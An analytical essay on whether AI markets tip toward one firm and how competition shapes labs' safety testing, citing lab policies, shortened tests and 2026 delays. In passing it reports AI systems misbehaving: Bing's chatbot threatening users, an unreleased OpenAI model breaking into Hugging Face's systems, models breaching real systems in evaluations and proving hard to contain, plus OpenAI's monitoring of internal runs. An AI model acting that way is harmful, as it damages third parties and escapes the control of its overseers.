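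The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that the price of the cheapest class of models halves every 1.1 years, while the price of flagship models shows no clear trend. Falling prices do not prove that rivalry will last, because firms in a tipping market also cut prices hard before the tip. Korinek and Vipra report that in late 2024 many observers thought the leading labs barely covered their running costs, which would fit either lasting rivalry or a market about to tip.

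Du's measure of concentration is more informative. It adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. For model access, it fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly equivalent to going from two equal firms to five. If the market were tipping toward a single supplier, the measure should have risen.

The number of suppliers has grown as well. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Most of the newcomers will never lead the field, so a more useful count is the number of developers offering the best quality available at some price, which rose from 2 to 8 in three years. A developer typically kept that position for only a few months.

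### Which parts could tip

Competition to sell model access to developers looks likely to last, because customers can switch providers, cheap substitutes exist, and the lead keeps changing hands. The main threat to it is the rising cost of building frontier models. Korinek and Vipra point out that as this cost rises, a market of a given size can support fewer labs. So far the market has grown fast enough to compensate. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. But Anthropic alone has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity. If growth stalled, some labs could not pay their bills, and competition might continue among two or three firms instead of eight.

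Consumer assistants are harder to classify because ChatGPT's share depends on what one counts. By June 2026 its share of the assistant market had fallen below half for the first time, according to Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026). Fortune (2026) had already reported a similar fall among mobile apps. But when the firm Graphite combined website visits with app sessions, ChatGPT had more than four fifths of the total, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

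| Measure | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of website visits | February 2025 | 76.5% | 5.6% | 1.4% | Momentic |
| Share of website visits | October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | Momentic |
| Share of the app market | January 2026 | 45.3% | 25.2% | not given | Fortune |
| American adults who ever use it | February 2026 | 44% | 24% | 6% | Pew Research Center |
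| Share of website and app sessions | September 2026 | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% | EconoTimes |

The measures differ because some count users and others count how often people visit. Someone who opens ChatGPT every day and Gemini once a month counts as one user of each, but accounts for about thirty ChatGPT sessions and only one Gemini session. In September 2026 Gemini's website had about 64 per cent as many visitors as ChatGPT's, but fewer than half as many visits. This suggests that many people have tried a rival but still use ChatGPT by habit.

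That habit gives OpenAI a large advantage, but not yet self-reinforcing dominance. Visits to ChatGPT's website were 2 per cent lower in October 2026 than a year earlier, while visits to Claude's rose more than sixfold. ChatGPT's share has recovered a little, however, from a low of 53.7 per cent in May. The market is still open, but OpenAI is well ahead and is the most likely winner if the market tips. Google is best able to prevent that.

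Personal agents are the most likely of the four to tip. They combine high switching costs with a possible network effect, if other businesses start to build for the most popular agent. The OECD lists tipping as a main risk for AI applications, but not for the underlying models. Agents are so new that most people have never chosen one, and reliable market shares for them do not yet exist. If any part of the industry is in its pre-tipping window, it is probably this one. A lab that delays by a month could therefore lose customers who would have stayed for years.

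AI used inside labs for research has no customers or market share, so it can tip only in the looser sense that one lab gets so far ahead that rivals no longer catch up. Public models have similar scores, which suggests that this had not happened by November 2026, but those scores are weak evidence about models that labs keep to themselves. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a think-tank paper, treats internal use as a separate line of business and warns that it may hinder transparency and create risks that governments find hard to manage. A lab competing on research speed would be tempted to cut back on work that customers never see, such as monitoring the models that run its experiments.

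If research tipped toward one lab, the competition for developers and consumers could end too, even if they could switch providers easily. A lab that improved its models much faster than everyone else could soon offer something no rival could match.

### What labs expect

A lab decides how long to test before anyone knows whether its market will tip. What matters for its decision is how likely it thinks a tip is. In the three-step market, a shortcut was worth 2.56 to a firm level with its rival, against 1.67 in the endless rivalry. A lab that gives a tip the probability p values the shortcut at

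2.56p + 1.67(1 − p)

If the shortcut's expected cost is 2, a lab that is sure rivalry will last does not take it. A lab takes the shortcut for as long as it believes the probability of tipping, p, is above about 37 per cent, even if the market in fact has no chance of tipping.

Some beliefs that the market is tipping are soon disproved. Anyone who thought in 2023 that GPT-4 had settled the competition had to reconsider within about a year. Other beliefs are much harder to disprove. A lab that expects AI research to accelerate rapidly once models become good enough can explain every change of leader as the last one before the decisive stage. The lab may be right, but because past rivalry can't refute its belief, that belief could keep pressure on safety near its peak for years in a market that never tips. This error would do more harm than the earlier comparison of the two markets implied,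 because the pressure would be as intense as in a tipping market but last as long as in one that never tips.

Outsiders cannot easily tell what labs believe about tipping. Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments show that it expects enormous demand, but several labs could share that demand. The commitments also create pressure, because the company has to pay for the capacity whether or not a model is ready for sale. Korinek and Vipra compare the situation to the digital platforms of the early 2000s, when many entrants accepted years of losses because each hoped to tip the market in its own favor. Competition stayed intense even though most of them were wrong about who would win.

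### Measures that make a tip less likely

Competition authorities have their own reasons to act early. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi write that many officials admitted to them that their agencies had missed or underestimated the forces that made earlier digital markets winner-take-most. The two also argue that keeping a market open is far easier than reopening it later.

Since 2018, the European Union's data protection law has entitled people to get a machine-readable copy of the personal data they provided to a company and pass it to another, a right known as data portability. This should cover a user's old conversations with an AI assistant. European regulators' guidance excludes what a company has inferred from that data, so a user who switches may lose the profile that made the old assistant feel familiar. The user also has to grant the new agent access to each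 connected account again.

Korinek and Vipra also suggest ways to make switching between providers easier. Common standards for programming interfaces would help businesses switch, and services that offer several labs' models for one flat fee would help consumers, who have little reason to pay for a second subscription.

Germany has a rule aimed at preventing markets from tipping. Section 20(3a) of its competition act, the GWB, took effect in January 2021. It applies to firms with superior market power on platform and network markets even if they are not yet dominant, so the authorities can act before a market has tipped. Such a firm may not obstruct its rivals' efforts to build their own network effects if this creates a serious risk of considerably restricting competition on the merits. A platform that penalised its customers for also using a competitor would be an obvious target.

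The rule fits some parts of AI better than others. Korinek and Vipra note that one ChatGPT user gains little directly when others join, so a lab that sells model access may have few network effects for anyone to obstruct. A personal agent that connects users with shops is much closer to the platforms German lawmakers had in mind. The rule also does not stop a lab from tipping a market simply by having the best model, because that is competition on the merits.

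If these measures work, they weaken the feedback in a market. In the three-step market, for example, halving the feedback would mean that each step of lead adds 5 percentage points to the chance of gaining the next one. The stake at a tie, where pressure peaks, would fall from 51 points to 42. But the average contest would lengthen from 5.8 steps to 7.1, and the total pressure, measured by adding up the stakes over the whole contest, would rise from 236 points to 265.

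Whether firms then take fewer shortcuts depends on how much they lose by taking one. The table is again based on the assumption that a shortcut adds 5 points to the chance of gaining a step.

| Expected cost of a shortcut to the firm | Shortcuts per firm, original feedback | Shortcuts per firm, half the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | About 2 | None |
| 2.0 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| 1.0 | 5.8 | 7.1 |

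Portability is a better safety measure in a country with strict liability than in one without it. When accidents cost a firm a lot, a lower peak in the pressure makes many safety shortcuts unprofitable. If accidents cost it little, the shortcuts are profitable at either level of feedback, and a longer contest only gives firms more occasions to take them. If portability kept the market from tipping altogether, the pressure on safety would continue indefinitely.

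Easier switching also changes how much business a lab loses from a single delay. Suppose a lab holds a model back for a month. Where switching is hard, 20 customers leave and stay away for three years, a loss of 720 customer-months. Where it is easy, 100 leave but return after three months, a loss of 300. The lab therefore has more reason to finish its tests where switching is easy, even though more customers leave. However, it will face the same loss again at the next release. And if switching were easier still, so that 300 customers left for three months, the loss would be 900 customer-months, more than where switching is hard.

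Portability lets customers punish a lab after an accident by leaving, even if the lab already dominates the market. This advantage does not depend on the pace of competition, but it applies only to harm that customers notice and care about.

Remedies for the research loop involve a harder choice. Korinek and Vipra consider requiring labs to share research results and give outsiders quick access to their most capable tools, with limits on both for safety. Sharing would keep followers close behind the leader, making a runaway lead less likely. But it would also keep more labs at the frontier, and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, each lab would then put a larger share of its resources into speed. Sharing only safety research would avoid much of this problem but do little to keep the market from tipping.

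## When AI labs have cut or kept safety work

The labs' conduct since 2023 is also evidence of which kind of competition they face. In a tipping contest, labs should take most of their safety shortcuts while the lead in some part of the market is open, and ease off once one of them is clearly ahead. In a lasting rivalry, they should take similar shortcuts from one release to the next, whatever the gap between them.

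| Situation | Tipping contest | Lasting rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Labs are level | Large and frequent shortcuts | Moderate shortcuts at each release |
| One lab is well ahead | Few shortcuts | No change |
| One lab has won a segment | Almost no rushing in that segment | Does not arise |
| An accident makes shortcuts costlier to the firm | Fewer shortcuts | Fewer shortcuts |

The two predictions are harder to tell apart than they appear in the table. In the three-step market, firms that expect to lose 2 by taking a shortcut still take it in about three quarters of the steps before the market tips. A tipping contest therefore also produces shortcuts at most releases, as long as the labs stay close. The useful evidence comes from releases made while one lab was well ahead, and there have been few since 2023.

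### The first chatbot race

Google's response to ChatGPT is one of the most direct examples of a rival's launch leading to plans for faster review. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and Google soon declared a "code red" over the threat to its search engine (Goldman, 2025). The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI and to set up a "green lane" for approving products faster.

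On 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced its chatbot Bard, Microsoft added a chatbot built on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. Within days the chatbot had threatened users and urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft capped conversations at five questions. The company said that long conversations confused the model, and that the only way to improve such a product was to let people use it.

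The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tried an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without prior approval from the safety board it ran with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied this and later confirmed it. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 and released it on 14 March 2023, five weeks after Microsoft had made a version of it available to the public.

Microsoft's position resembled that of the follower in the three-step market, which gambles because it has little left to lose. Bing had about 3 per cent of the world's searches and Google more than 90, and Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. Google had more to protect, and its parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after Bard got a fact wrong in an advertisement. Bing's share of searches hardly moved over the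 following year.

### From six months to a few days

OpenAI's own testing periods then shrank. It launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

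On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to assess new models. Eight people familiar with the matter described less thorough tests with fewer resources, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week for a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

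OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient. Four days after the report, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described a growing set of automated evaluations that could keep up with more frequent releases, alongside slower "deep dives" by experts. The company said it could release models faster because it could now improve them without a major new training run.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and known risks. In 2023, the company had promised the White House that it would publish such reports for significant new models. The card appeared about three weeks after the release. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental and had already tested the model for safety. She also said that Google was launching models more often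 to keep up with a fast-moving industry. If the tests took place as she described, users lost little protection, but outsiders had no way to check until the card appeared.

### The code red of December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. On 1 December, Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI. The company moved staff and computing power to ChatGPT and delayed several other projects. It released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

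OpenAI denied that the code red had determined the model's release date. Fidji Simo, who ran its consumer and business products, said the model had been in development for many months, according to *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025). Selected customers had been trying it for several weeks, so OpenAI must have had a working version before the code red. Simo called safety a top priority and said OpenAI released models only when it was confident that staff had followed the safety protocols.

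Other accounts are less reassuring. A report reposted in Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* says OpenAI planned to launch the model later in December but brought the date forward under pressure from competitors. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* says some employees reportedly asked for more time to improve the model. Both versions can be true, because a lab can have a finished model and still shorten the wait before release. But improving a model is different from testing its safety, and none of these accounts says that OpenAI dropped a safety test. The episode is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI cut corners, although it is good evidence of competitive pressure.

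Gemini 3 hurt ChatGPT less than Altman had feared, and OpenAI expected the code red to be short, ending in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety policies with provisions about competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective. The update came shortly after the reports of shortened testing, according to The Decoder.

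The conditions make the clause hard to use secretly, but it still gives a lab a formal way to relax its own rules when another lab takes a shortcut. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, the clearest pattern was that players copied a rival's unsafe move.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that if one developer pauses and others do not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor, one executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense with competitors "blazing ahead". Anthropic did not cite any particular release by a rival.

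The old promise had always had exceptions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces them to a footnote.

| Date | Company | When rivals matter | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | A reckless developer is about to cause a global catastrophe | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections | Anthropic might lower its own and press the US government to act |
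| April 2025 | OpenAI | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements, on four conditions |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic has a clear lead, or every competitor near the frontier can argue strongly that its model is safe | Anthropic will delay as long as it takes to meet a high standard |

Anthropic used to promise strong protections by default, which it could lower if other labs did not follow. Now its default is lower, and it promises more only if other labs match it or if it is well ahead. It kept all the protections it already had and added regular public reports on the risks of its models.

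If Anthropic has a significant lead, it has committed to delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The commitment applies only to models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. It closely resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, in which the leading team takes fewer risks the further ahead it is. The commitment does not bind Anthropic when labs are level, although the policy says the company would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

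The new policy has a table with two columns, one listing what Anthropic will do whatever others do and the other listing what it thinks the whole industry should do. The gap between them is a rough measure of corner-cutting. For example, protection of model weights against the best-resourced state attackers now appears only as a recommendation for the industry. Part of the gap has other causes, though. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that the highest level of security is not yet possible at any pace.

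Williams and Freund note that, apart from rivalry, the old policy itself gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have triggered expensive protections or a pause. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later the rewritten policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, though its rules did not strictly require one.

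Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but changed their minds. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company would break. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added reporting.

### Who held back, and who made them

Labs have also delayed releases and given up sales for safety. Time reported in 2024 that Anthropic had finished its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. The delay probably cost Anthropic a great deal of money, and it did not prevent the race.

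In 2026 such cases became more common, but the companies did not choose all of them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its model most capable of cyberattacks | Anthropic |
| 12 June to 1 July | Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models | The US government |
| Mid-2026 | OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request |
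| 7 August | OpenAI slowed work on a new model, Astra | OpenAI, under its own framework |
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold | OpenAI |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a six-week delay | Anthropic |

The June withdrawal is weak evidence of what Anthropic would have done on its own. The Commerce Department used export controls to force the withdrawal, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

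No law required OpenAI's decision on Astra, but the company was following its own rule. Its framework requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, for any model with "critical" capabilities, meaning ones that could create entirely new routes to severe harm. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cyberattacks. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the government voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). That same week, the administration was briefing companies on its own plans for evaluating models before release, so the labs knew that rules might follow if they did nothing.

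In an earlier accident, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by no longer running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case what could restart. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on models it meant to release.

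The statement also shows that OpenAI had previously monitored only the training and internal use it thought riskiest, not every run in which a model could use tools. The new system checks the model's internal activity at every step and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Staff are expected to stop a run if they cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. These measures add roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored runs, extra computing that a less careful rival would avoid.

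OpenAI does not seem to have fallen behind because of the pause, since GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied for the best public benchmark score in November. If Altman and his colleagues had feared that a two-week delay would decide the market, they would have had a strong reason not to pause.

Labs then began to call for restraint across the industry. Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). A day later, on 12 September, Dario Amodei published his call to slow the industry. He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reports. Altman accepted that shifting attention to safety would involve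 a tradeoff and said it would be worth making, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

These statements are easy to make, and a lab that wants its rivals to slow down has reason to make them. The reports from inside the companies are harder to dismiss as positioning. On 24 November Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that both companies had found those models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

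Six days later, Anthropic announced a six-week delay for its latest frontier model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company wanted time to develop new protections, and that Amodei might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. If only general release stops, Anthropic can still use the model for its own research, where a lead may matter most. Anthropic had told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

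The delay also came at a convenient time, three weeks after the release of Claude Fable 5.2, which had just set a benchmark record. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors evidently did not think a six-week delay would lose the company its market, though some may have taken it as a sign that the next model was very powerful.

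The same day, OpenAI published its own proposal for safety checks that every lab would have to pass before building more capable models. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company said its pause had hurt its competitive position and argued that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors.

### Which prediction fits better

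| Episode | State of the contest | Which pattern it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Microsoft, early 2023 | A new market with no settled leader | Tipping contest |
| OpenAI's one-week tests, May 2024 | Models close; ChatGPT far ahead with consumers | Lasting rivalry |
| OpenAI's shorter tests and Google's late card, spring 2025 | Models close; ChatGPT far ahead with consumers | Lasting rivalry |
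| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Google had just taken the lead on many benchmarks | Tipping contest, if OpenAI cut safety work at all |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Models close | Either |
| Delays of August and November 2026 | Models close | Neither, unless shortcuts had become costlier |

The evidence fits lasting rivalry somewhat better than a tipping market. OpenAI reportedly shortened its safety tests in 2024 and again in 2025, while ChatGPT was far ahead of other assistants. In a tipping market, a firm that far ahead should have been rushing less. The reported fall in testing time from six months to one week and then to days also resembles the gradual drift that repeated deadlines can cause. But OpenAI led in consumer use rather than technology. If its managers thought the best model would eventually take the whole market, they had reason to think the race was close throughout.

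The early episodes look more like competition for a market that no company had yet won. Google and Microsoft both relaxed their usual caution within about three months of ChatGPT's launch, when nobody knew whether chatbots would replace search engines. The code red shows that competition can also intensify suddenly within a lasting rivalry when the lead changes hands.

The delays of 2026 do not fit either pattern well, because the labs held back while they were close competitors. The most likely explanation is that the consequences of shortcuts had become more serious, since serious enough consequences deter firms even when they are tied. A model that breaks into another company's systems brings lawsuits, angry customers and government attention, and such an incident may also have changed what the people in charge believed about the danger. Such a change would restrain labs in either kind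 of market, so the delays do not help distinguish the two.

None of these episodes involves personal agents, the part of the market most likely to tip toward one dominant firm. The tipping pattern should be clearest there, and evidence of how labs test agents could change the conclusion.

### What blurs the comparison

A shorter test is not always a worse one. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a model that helps to show how much this matters. In it, the chance that tests catch a model that has crossed a danger threshold is

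1 − exp(−S)

where S is the sensitivity of the tests, added up over the range between the threshold and the model's true level of danger. Suppose that six months of testing gives S = 2.3, so that it catches 90 per cent of such models, and that S grows in proportion to testing time. One week of the same tests would catch only 8 per cent. If automation made each week ten times as productive, one week would catch 59 per cent. To get back to 90 per cent, each week would have to be 26 times as productive.

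OpenAI's explanation for its shorter tests could therefore be right, but only if automation improved the tests enormously. Automated tests are also better at repeating known checks than at finding unforeseen dangers, and the abilities that took testers two months to discover in GPT-4 may have been unforeseen. Bova and colleagues add that competition can keep labs from building good tests and from acting on the results.

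Frequent testing can also lower the quality of each test if the schedule forces evaluators to rush. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished one round three days late and that the extra time had allowed better work. It lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed evaluations, a change that would look like a cut in safety work if measured by tests per year.

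Incidents come to light unevenly. Anthropic did not discover until after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Most reports of shortened tests concern OpenAI, which has been famous for longest and has many former employees who talk to journalists. A lab whose staff talk less to journalists could have cut more without outsiders knowing. A company that publishes a detailed policy also opens itself to criticism for weakening it, which a company that made no promises avoids.

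There are also too few cases to detect even a large difference reliably. Suppose that labs shorten their tests at 60 per cent of releases when they are level and at 30 per cent when one is well ahead. An 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, would require about 42 releases of each kind. If four labs each released a major model every three months, and half the releases came when one lab was well ahead, that would take more than five years.

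### The data a real test needs

Days of testing per release would help much more than a count of scandals, because small changes become visible and fewer releases are needed. A simple test would fit

testing days = lab's usual level + a × gap + b × productivity of the tests

where the gap is the number of months between the lab's model and its closest rival's. A tipping contest predicts that a is positive, because labs test for longer when the gap is wide. Lasting rivalry predicts that a is close to zero. Giving each lab its own usual level compares it only with itself, as the weightlifting study compared each athlete at different ranks.

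Researchers would have to measure the gap between labs on the day training ends, because a lab that then tests for an extra month before release falls a month further behind. If they measured it at release, careful labs would look as if they had been careful because they were behind.

Comparing a company's release plans before and after a rival's surprise launch would show most clearly whether competition led it to cut safety testing. When Gemini 3 appeared, OpenAI presumably had a planned date for GPT-5.2 and a list of tests to finish before it. A trusted outsider with copies of both could have checked whether the date moved and which tests the company dropped. The outsider would also need to know how many dangers the tests usually find per week, and whether a bad result had ever delayed a release. The companies that signed the White House Accord have promised to hire auditors, who could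 record all this without revealing anything about how the models work. The auditors would have to start before the next surprise launch, because a company can easily change its account of its plans afterward.
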